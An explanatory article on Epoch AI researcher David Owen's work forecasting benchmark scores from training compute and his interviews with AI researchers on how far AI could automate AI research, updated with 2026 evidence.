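# David Owen of Epoch AI on predicting benchmark progress and automating AI research

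## David Owen's work at Epoch AI and the ideas behind it

David Owen is a senior researcher at Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development and uses it to forecast the technology's future. He has published there since at least 2023. He mainly studies how well the resources that go into AI systems predict what those systems will be able to do, and how much of the work of scientists, including AI researchers, such systems could take over. He is still working on the second question, which he and Bye answered with "not yet" in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026).

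Epoch AI began in 2022. In *Announcing Epoch*, its founders introduced themselves with a dataset on the computing power behind more than 100 machine learning models. Much of the institute's work is still measuring the inputs to AI, which now include chip shipments, data centres and AI companies' spending. For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI, which lists Owen among its senior researchers, also offers custom research and advice to clients.

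Three of Owen's studies build on one another, and the two later ones had outside backers. In a 2024 paper, he tested how well the computing power used to train language models predicts their scores on standard tests. Later that year, he published *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen 2024), a report on interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work and how much of it AI might do. The interviews were funded by the UK AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), a government body that tests advanced AI models. It wanted to know why researchers' predictions differ so much and how to test AI models for the abilities this work requires.

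The third and longest study is Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025), which has a web version under Owen's name, *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025). Owen extends current trends to the end of the decade and asks what they would mean for science. Google DeepMind commissioned the report. A notice on the cover attributes the conclusions to the authors alone, but Google DeepMind is one of the companies whose progress Owen forecasts, and it has reason to welcome a forecast of continued growth.

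### Compute, benchmarks and trend lines

Training a language model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, which gradually improve its predictions of text. Training compute is the total number of these operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Researchers compare totals in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Compared with a model trained using 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), one trained using 10²⁵ FLOP took one order of magnitude more compute, and one trained using 10²⁷ FLOP took three orders of magnitude more, or 1,000 times as much. Running a finished model also takes compute, and this "inference compute" has become more important since developers began to let models reason at length before they answer.

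Scaling means training with more compute, and usually more data, expecting a more capable model. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats scaling as the main driver of progress. On this view, better algorithms and data matter mainly because they let developers use more compute. Owen acknowledges that this is a key uncertainty, because AI could improve faster than he predicts if compute is not the bottleneck.

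The usual measure of a model's improvement is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a set scoring rule. Evaluation means judging more broadly what a system can do, and may add experiments and expert interpretation to benchmark scores. GPQA is a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions at PhD level, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Epoch AI found that, across many models, GPQA scores had recently risen by about 14 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, if one model scores 40%, one would expect a model with ten times the compute to score about 54%. The rate can't hold forever because no model can score above 100%, so forecasters often replace the straight line with an S-curve, which levels off near a ceiling.

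Extending a trend beyond the data in this way is called extrapolation. The compute behind the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Five more years at the lower rate would multiply it by about a thousand (4^5 = 1,024), which is the source of the headline figure for the largest models of 2030. The method has passed at least one test, because continuing the 2020 trend would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 reasonably accurately. But past growth doesn't guarantee future growth. Owen assumes that recent growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason why it can't, so he has to look for such reasons in the supply of money, data, chips and electricity.

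### Automation task by task

Owen starts from labour economics when considering how AI affects work. Economists who study automation mostly look at tasks rather than whole occupations. A task is any unit of work that produces output, such as moving an object, doing a calculation or passing on information. Economists focus on tasks because technology can change what people do all day almost beyond recognition while their occupation still exists, as has happened with secretaries and software engineers.

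Owen set out this approach with Tamay Besiroglu in a 2023 review of the economic literature, Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation*. They distinguish three forms of automation. In full automation, technology does the task in place of a person. In partial automation, a person still does the task but gets more done. Deskilling lowers the skill a task requires, so a less experienced worker can do it about as well as an expert.

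The case studies in the review suggest that AI had already produced all three by 2023:

- Yilmaz and colleagues studied online translators after Google introduced AI translation in 2016–2017. In the language pairs it covered, the value of translators' transactions fell by about 30% relative to other pairs. The loss fell mostly on routine translation, while more creative adaptation saw no decline. That looks like full automation of the routine part, although nobody knows how much correcting the customers then did themselves.
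- Tabachnyk and Nikolov found that a code-completion tool inside Google cut programmers' iteration time by 6%, a modest case of partial automation.
- Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant made customer support agents 14% more productive. The weaker, less experienced agents accounted for the gain and the best ones saw no significant benefit, which is what deskilling would produce.

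The same tool can also help with one task and do harm in another. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. When developing ideas for new products, the consultants worked 25% faster and their quality scores rose by more than 40%. On business problems that the experimenters chose because the model handled them badly, the share of correct answers fell by 19%. Any single figure for how far AI can automate consulting would have hidden this difference between tasks.

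The effect of automation also depends on what workers do with the time they save. When a machine takes over one task, people move to the remaining tasks, which then matter more to the final result. If writing code takes almost no time, deciding what code to write becomes a larger part of a programmer's job. This makes automation hard to forecast from a list of today's tasks, because the list changes. It is also why the difference between full and partial automation matters to Owen. If a researcher still has to supervise every step, the researcher's hours limit the gain.

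The task approach needs a list of tasks. For the economy as a whole, economists use O\*NET, a database that breaks occupations down into tasks, skills and abilities. AI research had nothing so detailed when Owen began his interviews, but his colleagues at Epoch AI have since made a first attempt. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, based on the researchers' own judgement.

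### The record of earlier automation forecasts

Most of the 2023 review concerns attempts to predict which tasks machines would take over. Owen and Besiroglu sort them into three methods.

The most common method is to rate the features of tasks. Frey and Osborne (2013) asked AI researchers whether machines could soon take over 70 occupations fully, then used nine skill variables from O\*NET to estimate the answer for the rest. They concluded that about half of US employment was at high risk of automation. Arntz and colleagues (2016) started from the same scores but looked at the tasks of individual workers, and put the share at 9% across the OECD countries. Most of the gap comes from analyzing individual workers' tasks instead of whole occupations. Eloundou and colleagues (2023) later asked more precisely whether a system like ChatGPT could at least double the speed of a task, and had both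 people and GPT-4 rate the tasks.

Patent matching does not rely on expert opinion. Webb (2019) extracted verb-noun pairs from the text of AI patents and looked for the same pairs in descriptions of work tasks. Tasks with more overlap were considered more exposed to AI. The remaining method is to ask AI researchers when automation will come, and it is the only one that gives dates. In one such survey, by Stein-Perlman and colleagues (2022), the median researcher thought AI might be able to do everything a truck driver does within 10 years, and the work of every occupation within 80. These answers concern what would be technically possible and leave out cost, regulation and whether anyone would want the result.

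Owen and Besiroglu compared the AI-focused ratings occupation by occupation and found hardly any agreement. In the closest pair, one rating explained 8% of the variation in the other, and the remaining pairs had no correlation. The ratings may capture different aspects of exposure to AI, but they can't all accurately measure the same thing.

In his interview report, Owen calls the record of forecasts based on task ratings and patent matching mixed. Across the whole economy, they explained perhaps 1–10% of the changes in hiring and wages in earlier waves of automation. The rest came from other causes or from aspects of automation that the ratings missed. Those earlier waves also mostly involved ordinary software and industrial robots. The evidence on AI was even thinner in 2023. The best of it came from job advertisements. Acemoglu and colleagues (2020) found that firms with more exposure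 to AI advertised more AI positions and fewer of the positions that AI might affect.

Owen wants to know when AI could take over, say, half the hours that researchers spend developing a leading language model. A rating that explains a few per cent of past changes is of little use for this. Surveys cover AI research and a more distant future, but their answers range from years to centuries and seldom include the reasons. Owen's interviews were meant to bring out those reasons. Eight people can't settle when automation will come, but each can explain in an hour's conversation which parts of the job look hard for a machine.

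### How the three studies fit together

The three studies rest on one chain of reasoning. Compute predicts benchmark scores, scores indicate which tasks AI can do, and some of those tasks affect how fast research goes. Anyone who accepts every step can use a forecast of computing power to make one about science. The evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

The best supported of these claims is that benchmark scores can be predicted from compute, which Owen tested himself in his 2024 benchmark paper. Epoch AI uses that paper in *AI in 2030* to support the statement that, once models have begun to improve on a task, further scaling predictably improves them in most cases. The statement doesn't cover benchmarks on which models still do no better than chance. There is no trend to extend in those cases, so it's hard to say how much more compute models will need before they start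 to improve. A new training method can also raise scores suddenly, as happened with the models that reason before they answer.

How well benchmark scores predict which tasks AI can do depends on whether the benchmarks resemble real work. Owen argues in *AI in 2030* that many benchmarks, despite their faults, test abilities that would be useful in practice. However, benchmark makers tend to choose problems that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models specifically to do well on benchmarks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give both as reasons why scores have risen faster than AI's effect on the economy.

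The least certain question is how automating tasks affects research as a whole. If AI writes and debugs the code for experiments, researchers should be able to run more of them, but Owen says it is unclear how this would translate into faster projects. A laboratory may run out of compute for the extra experiments, or learn less and less from each one. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision. That figure measures the share of work done, which need not equal the gain in speed.

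If AI did speed up AI research substantially, progress might no longer follow the trends the forecast started from. *AI in 2030* includes this among the most credible reasons why growth could depart from its current trend.

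## Predicting benchmark scores from compute and past trends

In his 2024 paper, *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, Owen measured how accurately training compute predicts benchmark scores. He used eleven model architectures at 36 sizes, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. He tested forecasts on BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests for language models, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of its more difficult tasks. According to the abstract, when Owen extrapolated by one order of magnitude, his forecasts missed by an average of 6 percentage points for BIG-Bench Hard as a whole and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks.

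A whole benchmark is easier to predict than its parts because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If a forecaster overestimates a model's scores on two tasks by 20 and 16 points and underestimates its scores on two others by 22 and 14, the average miss is 18 points, but the forecast for the average score is right. If errors are independent, the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so nine tasks would cut it to a third, which is about the size of the drop from 18 points for single tasks to 6 for the whole benchmark. BIG-Bench Hard has more than nine tasks, so some of the errors were probably shared. For example, a model with unusually good training data may beat the forecast on most tasks at once, an error that averaging can't remove.

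A forecast for a broad benchmark is still useful with an error of 6 points, but an error of 18 points is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether a model will be able to do one particular job. At the recent growth rate, compute increases by an order of magnitude in roughly a year and a half. Epoch AI expects models in 2030 to use three orders of magnitude more compute than those of 2025, and the errors in the abstract don't show how accurate a forecast would be that far out.

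### Fitting an S-curve to dates

For *AI in 2030*, Owen used a simpler method that leaves compute out and plots scores against dates. The appendix to Epoch AI's report describes it in four steps:

1. Collect scores from leaderboards and model announcements, and keep only those that were plausibly the best at the time of publication.
2. Rescale the scores so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1.
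3. Fit a sigmoid to the rescaled scores against time.
4. Draw a 90% prediction interval around the curve, meaning a band that should contain nine out of ten new leading scores if the trend holds.

An invented example shows how the curve works. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives 25%. If the best model scores 55%, it has covered 30 of the 75 points between guessing and perfection, so its rescaled score is 0.40. A sigmoid is a straight line in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the rescaled score. For 0.40 the log-odds are −0.41. If they rise by 1.2 a year, the forecast is as follows:

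| Year | Log-odds | Rescaled score | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | −0.41 | 0.40 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 77% |
| 2 | 1.99 | 0.88 | 91% |
| 3 | 3.19 | 0.96 | 97% |

The same yearly step in log-odds adds 22 points in the first year and only 6 in the third. Small differences in slope therefore greatly change when a model nears the maximum score. If the log-odds rose by 0.8 a year, the model would take three years instead of two to reach 91%.

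The curve's ceiling is another source of error. Many benchmarks contain mislabelled answers, which put a perfect score out of reach, and nobody knows the highest plausible score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. Epoch AI expects this to make little difference to the fit, since most of the scores lie well below the ceiling. That is reasonable for the middle of the curve, but a forecast of when models will "solve" a benchmark depends on the top. The prediction interval covers only the scatter of past scores and the uncertainty in the fitted curve, and Epoch AI says the total uncertainty is larger.

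A forecaster who uses dates doesn't have to know how much compute went into each model. The date stands in for everything that improves over time, including compute, algorithms and data. The drawback is that if one of these changed pace, such as growth in compute halving tomorrow, the forecast would stay the same until new scores came in. Owen's benchmark forecasts therefore depend on his separate argument that compute can keep growing until 2030, even though the fit doesn't include compute.

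### What GPQA and GPT-4.5 add

*AI in 2030* includes newer evidence that training compute correlates with scores on GPQA, the science benchmark, across many models. The R² is 0.45, so differences in compute account for a little under half of the variation in scores. Models with the same training compute can still score very differently because developers use different architectures, data and training methods. Predictions are more accurate when a developer keeps these fixed and trains a larger version.

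GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, tested whether the trend would continue. Journalists had reported that researchers at leading laboratories were disappointed with the returns from larger training runs. GPT-4.5 scored about 20 points higher than GPT-4o on GPQA and about 26 points higher on a set of difficult mathematics problems. The recent trends were 14 and 19 points, respectively, per order of magnitude of compute, so both gains match what the trends predict for an increase of about 1.4 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI concludes that scaling was working roughly as expected. This is a loose check, because it covers only one pair of models and OpenAI doesn't publish their training compute.

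This method doesn't help with a benchmark on which every model still scores at chance. Mid-range scores are much more informative, and Epoch AI particularly recommends the method for benchmarks on which models have reached that range.

### Capability as a step between compute and scores

One way to deal with the differences between developers is to estimate a model's general ability first and predict its scores from that. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) did this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* for 77 models from 21 families (sets of models that a developer trains in the same way at different sizes). They applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores along which models differ most, to the models' scores on eight standard benchmarks. The first component, roughly a measure of general ability, explained nearly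 80% of the variation. Adding two more components, which emphasise reasoning and programming, raised the share to about 97%.

Their method links compute to a new task through two equations:

S = θ log C + ν

E = σ(βS + α)

C is training compute, S is the model's capability, E is its result on the task and σ is the sigmoid. The values of θ and ν differ between families, while α and β are the same for all. Families can therefore differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but two models with the same capability should do equally well on the task.

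Within each model family, the first equation fits very well, with an R² above 0.9, but the slopes differ widely between families. A tenfold increase in compute raised the first component by 0.52 in Meta's Llama 2 family and by only 0.13 in its older OPT family. This helps explain why compute looks like a much weaker predictor when all models are pooled, as in the GPQA figure.

Ruan and colleagues could also predict abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. When they plotted many models by capability, scores on these abilities followed a smooth sigmoid that could be estimated from weak models. They predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5, its predecessor. This makes it easier to predict progress on benchmarks where models still score at chance, because their capability can rise measurably on other tests first. But the method needs a new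 model's benchmark scores to place it on the capability scale, and it doesn't predict when a model of a given capability will arrive.

### A backtest of six methods

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods that do give dates or amounts of compute. Two predict a benchmark score directly from either training compute or release date. The other four first predict a general measure of ability and then convert it into a score. That measure is either the first principal component or a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers.

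The data came from 38 models and six benchmarks. The researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. Each forecast therefore used only data from earlier models. The table gives root-mean-square errors for leading models, in percentage points. These weight large misses more heavily than the average errors in Owen's 2024 paper, so the two aren't directly comparable.

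| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Predicting scores directly from date, the method closest to that of *AI in 2030*, came fifth out of six. Predicting them through a general measure of ability cut the error by up to a third. Each group had few leading models, so the ranking is noisy, and the small difference between the two direct methods means little. But the result suggests that Owen's fits, which treat each benchmark separately, leave out useful information from the others.

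Release dates predicted scores better than compute in both two-step comparisons, but only for leading models. Across all 38 models, Pimpale and colleagues found that release date was the worst predictor, which makes sense because developers release small, weak models alongside their best ones. At the frontier, a later date usually means both more compute and better algorithms. The compute figures also covered only the first stage of training, before developers refine a model's behaviour, and left out inference compute.

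Even a good forecasting method needs comparable scores, because a trend line that mixes results from simple and optimised set-ups may partly reflect improvements in the tools around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, solved about 33% of the problems on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple set of tools, and 62% with the best publicly known set-up. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for January 2026, of 54% with a simple set-up and 87% with an optimised one.

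### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks are also useful only briefly. A benchmark can't separate two models that both score near zero or both score near 100%, and models now pass through the range in between in months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of its researchers co-wrote the paper. The approach became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

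The index gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar ability, but over a narrower range.

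Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the scale can compare two models that never took the same test. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scale has no maximum.

The calculation uses neither dates nor compute, so it doesn't assume steady progress over time. Ho and colleagues still found a roughly linear rise among leading models. Their index also predicted the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, a separate measure of progress, with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks.

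Ho and colleagues combined the index with compute data and estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the estimate implies that better software has contributed at least as much as larger training runs. This fits the backtest, in which dates predicted scores better than compute did. If algorithmic progress itself depends on compute, as Owen argues, the two contributions can't be cleanly separated.

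The trend has steepened. Epoch AI finds that the leading scores rose by 6 points a year among models without a reasoning stage, and by 14 points a year among reasoning models, which arrived in September 2024. However well the older trend fitted past scores, extending it to November 2026 gives a score of about 146, far below the actual record of 174 by then.

The newer line has been more accurate in 2026, though not exact. Epoch AI fitted it to record-setting models up to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. Progress then fell slightly behind the line. Claude Opus 5 scored about 162 in late July, when the line was at 164, and no model had set a new record by mid-August. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The line predicted 168 for that week, with a 90% interval from about 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was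 at the upper edge of the interval and about five months ahead of the central forecast. Bogaart and colleagues say AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but caution that Fable 5.2 is a single data point.

It's also unclear how general the earlier acceleration was. Epoch AI first estimated it at 90% and dated it to April 2024, before the first reasoning models came out. In a later analysis, Epoch AI linked it to reasoning models but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Most of the available evidence comes from programming and mathematics, where answers are comparatively easy to check.

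A single score can hide such differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall ECI when it came out. It set a record of 170 on a version of the index restricted to mathematics, but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the institute expects of its employees.

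## Interviews with AI researchers about automating their work

Even an accurately predicted benchmark score doesn't show how much of a researcher's job an AI system could do. For his August 2024 report, Owen asked eight AI researchers and engineers about this in hour-long semi-structured interviews, using a prepared list of topics and following up on their answers. He first asked about a typical working day and what AI might take over in the next five years. Then he showed them two tasks from tests being developed for AI agents, and asked how much of their time an agent that could do those tasks would save.

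Owen looked for interviewees who had published at leading machine learning conferences or had similar experience. He found them through recent papers, professional contacts and referrals. Of the eight he interviewed, three worked at large industry laboratories or had recently left one, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one worked at a start-up. Four of the eight had helped develop large language models, either at leading laboratories or in leading open-source projects.

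He studied the answers by thematic analysis, labelling ideas that recurred in the interviews, comparing them across participants and going back over the material as new themes emerged. The report's counts come from this analysis and show how many people raised a point in open conversation, so someone who didn't mention an obstacle may still think it exists.

### Where the time goes

The participants described their research as a loop. They form a hypothesis, design an experiment, run it and analyse the results, which lead to the next hypothesis. Owen split these stages into smaller tasks and summarised how easily AI might automate each one:

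| Stage | Task | Outlook for automation |
|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning, such as choosing a research direction | Harder |
| | Detailed planning of experiments | Unclear |
| Designing experiments | Prototype engineering (writing a first working version) | Easier |
| | Performance engineering (making an existing system more efficient) | Unclear |
| | Debugging | Easier |
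| Running experiments | Organising training across many machines | Unclear |
| | Monitoring training runs | Easier |
| Analysing results | Working out what an experiment shows | Harder |

Research loops often contain smaller loops. A researcher testing a new architecture may hit a bug, then have to guess its cause and test the guess before continuing the main experiment. One participant expected to need about five rounds of debugging for a single fairly complex method. The work also differs between roles. Participants who ran small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, while one who worked at a larger scale kept a big spreadsheet just to schedule training jobs.

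Six participants stressed the importance of planning. If a researcher picks an unimportant topic, good execution can't make up for it. Planning seems to take little dedicated time, although it's hard to separate from reading and designing experiments. All eight participants said that engineering and debugging take a lot of time. An agent that did this work could save researchers many hours without helping them choose better projects.

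Owen's two accounts differ on how much engineering senior staff do. In the full report, he writes that the more senior participants spent less time on engineering as they moved into managing others. In a shorter web version, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen 2024), he calls engineering a core part of the work in all cases, even for people with more responsibility. The difference matters because a coding agent saves little time for someone who already leaves the coding to colleagues.

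### Predictions for the five years to 2029

Two participants were extremely optimistic and predicted that within five years a researcher would describe an experiment in ordinary language and an agent would write and run the code. Based on how they said they spent their time, this could automate at least half of their work. Four were somewhat optimistic and expected AI assistants to become more helpful but to take over few tasks completely. The other two were pessimistic and thought AI would help with routine programming but do little for research. One of them called a productivity gain of 20–50% an optimistic upper limit. Most participants said they had little confidence in their predictions.

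They agreed much more about the order of events. All eight expected automation in this period to centre on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on creating hypotheses or interpreting results. They also named similar obstacles, though they differed on how soon AI would overcome them:

| Obstacle | Participants who raised it | Of these, expected substantial improvement within five years |
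|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4 | 2 |
| Open-ended planning | 4 | 2 |
| Long-context reasoning | 3 | 1 |
| Deep reasoning | 2 | 0 |
| Novelty | 2 | 0 |

Reliability is a problem even when an agent is usually right. If it reports that a new method failed, the researcher has to find out whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. All four participants who raised the issue said that someone would have to inspect an unreliable agent's work. Open-ended planning means deciding what to do when the instructions give only a goal, such as raising a model's score from 75% to 80%. Long-context reasoning means using a large body of code effectively, not just loading it. Participants used "deep reasoning" to mean things like foreseeing how one design decision will affect the rest of a system.

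New research is hard for AI because it is, by definition, far from the examples in a model's training data. Two participants added that much of their ordinary work is also missing from the data. One dealt with faults in large computing clusters, which research papers rarely describe. The other had to work out how a chip was designed to write faster code for it.

Some participants also doubted that laboratories would use capable agents even if they had them. Three thought that agents might need so much compute that laboratories would prefer to use it for experiments and larger models. Two said that researchers need to know their code in detail. One of them argued that in original work, researchers understand a result partly by writing the code themselves and seeing every decision it involves. On this view, the time saved by delegating the coding may be lost later if an experiment gives a strange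 result.

### Two test tasks and what they would prove

The first of Owen's two example tasks concerned attention, the step in which a language model compares each word in its input with the others. Sparse attention saves compute by skipping most of these comparisons. The agent receives a model's code and trained weights, replaces the attention with a sparse version, trains the model a little further and measures how well it performs.

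In the second task, the agent must fix a concurrency bug in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. A chip can run several queues of operations, called streams, at once. If one stream reads data before another has finished writing it, the result may be wrong, and the error may disappear on the next run. Owen chose both tasks because they resemble real research work and were too hard for the AI systems of 2024, but easier than an unsolved research problem.

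Five of the eight participants predicted that an agent that could run well-defined experiments, such as the sparse attention task, would significantly speed up AI research. One of them had spent at least a month implementing different kinds of sparse attention and thought such an agent would automate 60% of their time. The other three participants expected little benefit, and one said it would save only hours or days in a project of several months. Six participants thought an agent that could debug code would help significantly. The sceptics pointed out that the hardest bugs produce mathematically wrong results without an error message.

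The two participants who were pessimistic about the next five years were also the ones who doubted that solving these tests would speed up research much. They could therefore accept the optimists' forecast of what agents will be able to do and still expect little acceleration. For example, if an agent takes over 60% of a researcher's hours and needs no checking, the researcher can finish up to 2.5 times as much work (1/0.4). If the researcher has to spend half of the saved time checking the agent's output, the gain falls to about 43% (1/0.7), which is within one pessimist's range of 20–50%. If the agent can do only five days' work in a 100-day project, the gain is about 5%.

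Five participants suggested detecting an acceleration by measuring how much more productive researchers become with AI tools, instead of testing agents that work alone. Most expected the gains to come from better assistants, and a test of autonomous agents could miss those gains entirely. The two extreme optimists preferred agent tests. Owen suggests using productivity measurements to follow gradual progress and agent tests to warn of a sudden jump.

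The participants advised people who design such tests to use tasks of varying difficulty in many different codebases, because a model may have seen a particular example in training. They also suggested comparing an agent's average result with its best one, and scoring the separate steps of a task to measure partial progress. For new tests, they proposed tedious jobs, such as monitoring training runs and reproducing errors, and open-ended ones, such as improving a system that has no obvious fault.

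### From saved hours to faster research

Eight people are too few to show what AI researchers in general think. Even if Owen had chosen them at random, five of the eight agreeing would be consistent with anywhere from about a quarter to about nine-tenths of all researchers agreeing. He didn't choose them at random, and people who accept an invitation to discuss automation may find the idea more plausible than their colleagues do.

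The estimates of time saved are also weak. Owen says a key limitation is that the study is qualitative, and he calls the participants' figures approximate and speculative. He proposes recording how researchers use their time, for example by capturing their screens, and linking the records to the obstacles they describe. Because saved hours may not lead to faster projects, he also suggests measuring the effect of AI tools on whole research projects, starting with small ones.

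Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews that asked directly about the overall pace of progress. The five participants, all current or former employees of leading AI companies, were interviewed in March 2024, before Owen's report came out. They imagined that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which comes to 900 times as much labour. They estimated that AI would progress only about 2 to 20 times faster, mainly because experiments would still take computing time. One thought ten years of progress would take four or five years, while another thought 60 years of progress would take three.

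The interviewers assumed that the company had enough extra compute to run all the copies, so the estimates don't account for agents competing with experiments for chips, a problem three of Owen's participants raised. The sample was even smaller than Owen's and came from the interviewers' own contacts, whose views they consider most typical of people who expect fast progress.

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations for a larger study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They were more interested than Owen in risk and regulation, including whether automated research could accelerate itself, but their participants described the work much as his had. Fifteen participants distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected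 having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was judging ideas, since AI can already produce plenty of them. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

Field and colleagues also found a divide that Owen's sample was too small to show. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers had seen the technology improve firsthand and said that earlier objections had proved false. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have reason to exaggerate to investors. The mix of employers among Owen's eight participants could therefore have affected his results considerably. Only 25 of the 182 people invited to the later study took part, so it has a selection problem too.

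Owen asked for measurements that more interviews can't replace. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 ways to collect them, using a description of AI research that roughly follows his. One, similar to his screen-recording idea, would use software to sort what researchers do on their computers into categories, such as writing code or reviewing AI output. A shift in their time from doing the work to directing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation, although hours don't measure mental effort or the quality of the result. Another proposal is to run experiments comparing people working alone, AI working alone and the two together.

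Chan and colleagues consider staff surveys easy to run but unreliable. Employees may overrate a tool because it is new, or underrate it once they are used to it. They may also stop counting a task that AI has taken over because they no longer see it as part of their job.

### A finer list of tasks

Owen's eight kinds of task are too broad to track automation closely, because AI may do one part of "monitoring training runs" long before another. The task list that Epoch AI published in June 2026 breaks the work down further. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon (also a co-author of the measurement paper) and Anson Ho wrote it and thank Owen for feedback. Envisioning lists its six categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. "Run" alone covers monitoring training runs, maintaining large hardware clusters and keeping finished models available to users, each with its own list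 of tasks.

The scale from 0 to 5 describes who does the work:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasional help with things like looking up facts or polishing text |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task while a human mostly drives |
| 3 | Does large parts under close human direction |
| 4 | Leads, doing most of the task from a general request while a human supervises |
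| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Owen's extreme optimists predicted at least level 4 for programming and running experiments, while the somewhat optimistic participants mostly expected about level 2. A shared scale makes such forecasts easier to compare. The authors compiled the list from earlier literature and brainstorming, and they warn that AI systems may not need to do every task on it because it is based on human work. For example, AI systems may not need written summaries if they can share results in other ways.

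### The predictions in late 2026

The five-year window runs until August 2029 and is not yet half over, but AI already does most of the coding at some leading companies. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 some engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped writing code themselves. According to VibeCodeHQ, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its production systems in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Google says AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in 2024 (TechSpot, *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*).

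The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to speed. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that nobody knows how to convert such shares into an effective speed-up for engineers. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its average engineer produces eight times as much code as in 2021–2025, but more code isn't necessarily more progress. When Anthropic polled 130 of its staff in March 2026, the median estimate was about four times as much output with its most capable model, according to VibeCodeHQ.

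Even the lower figure is well above the pessimist's limit of 20–50%. For that limit to be right, the median respondent would have to be overstating their output by a factor of more than two and a half. That is possible when a company surveys its own staff about its own product, but it would be a very large error.

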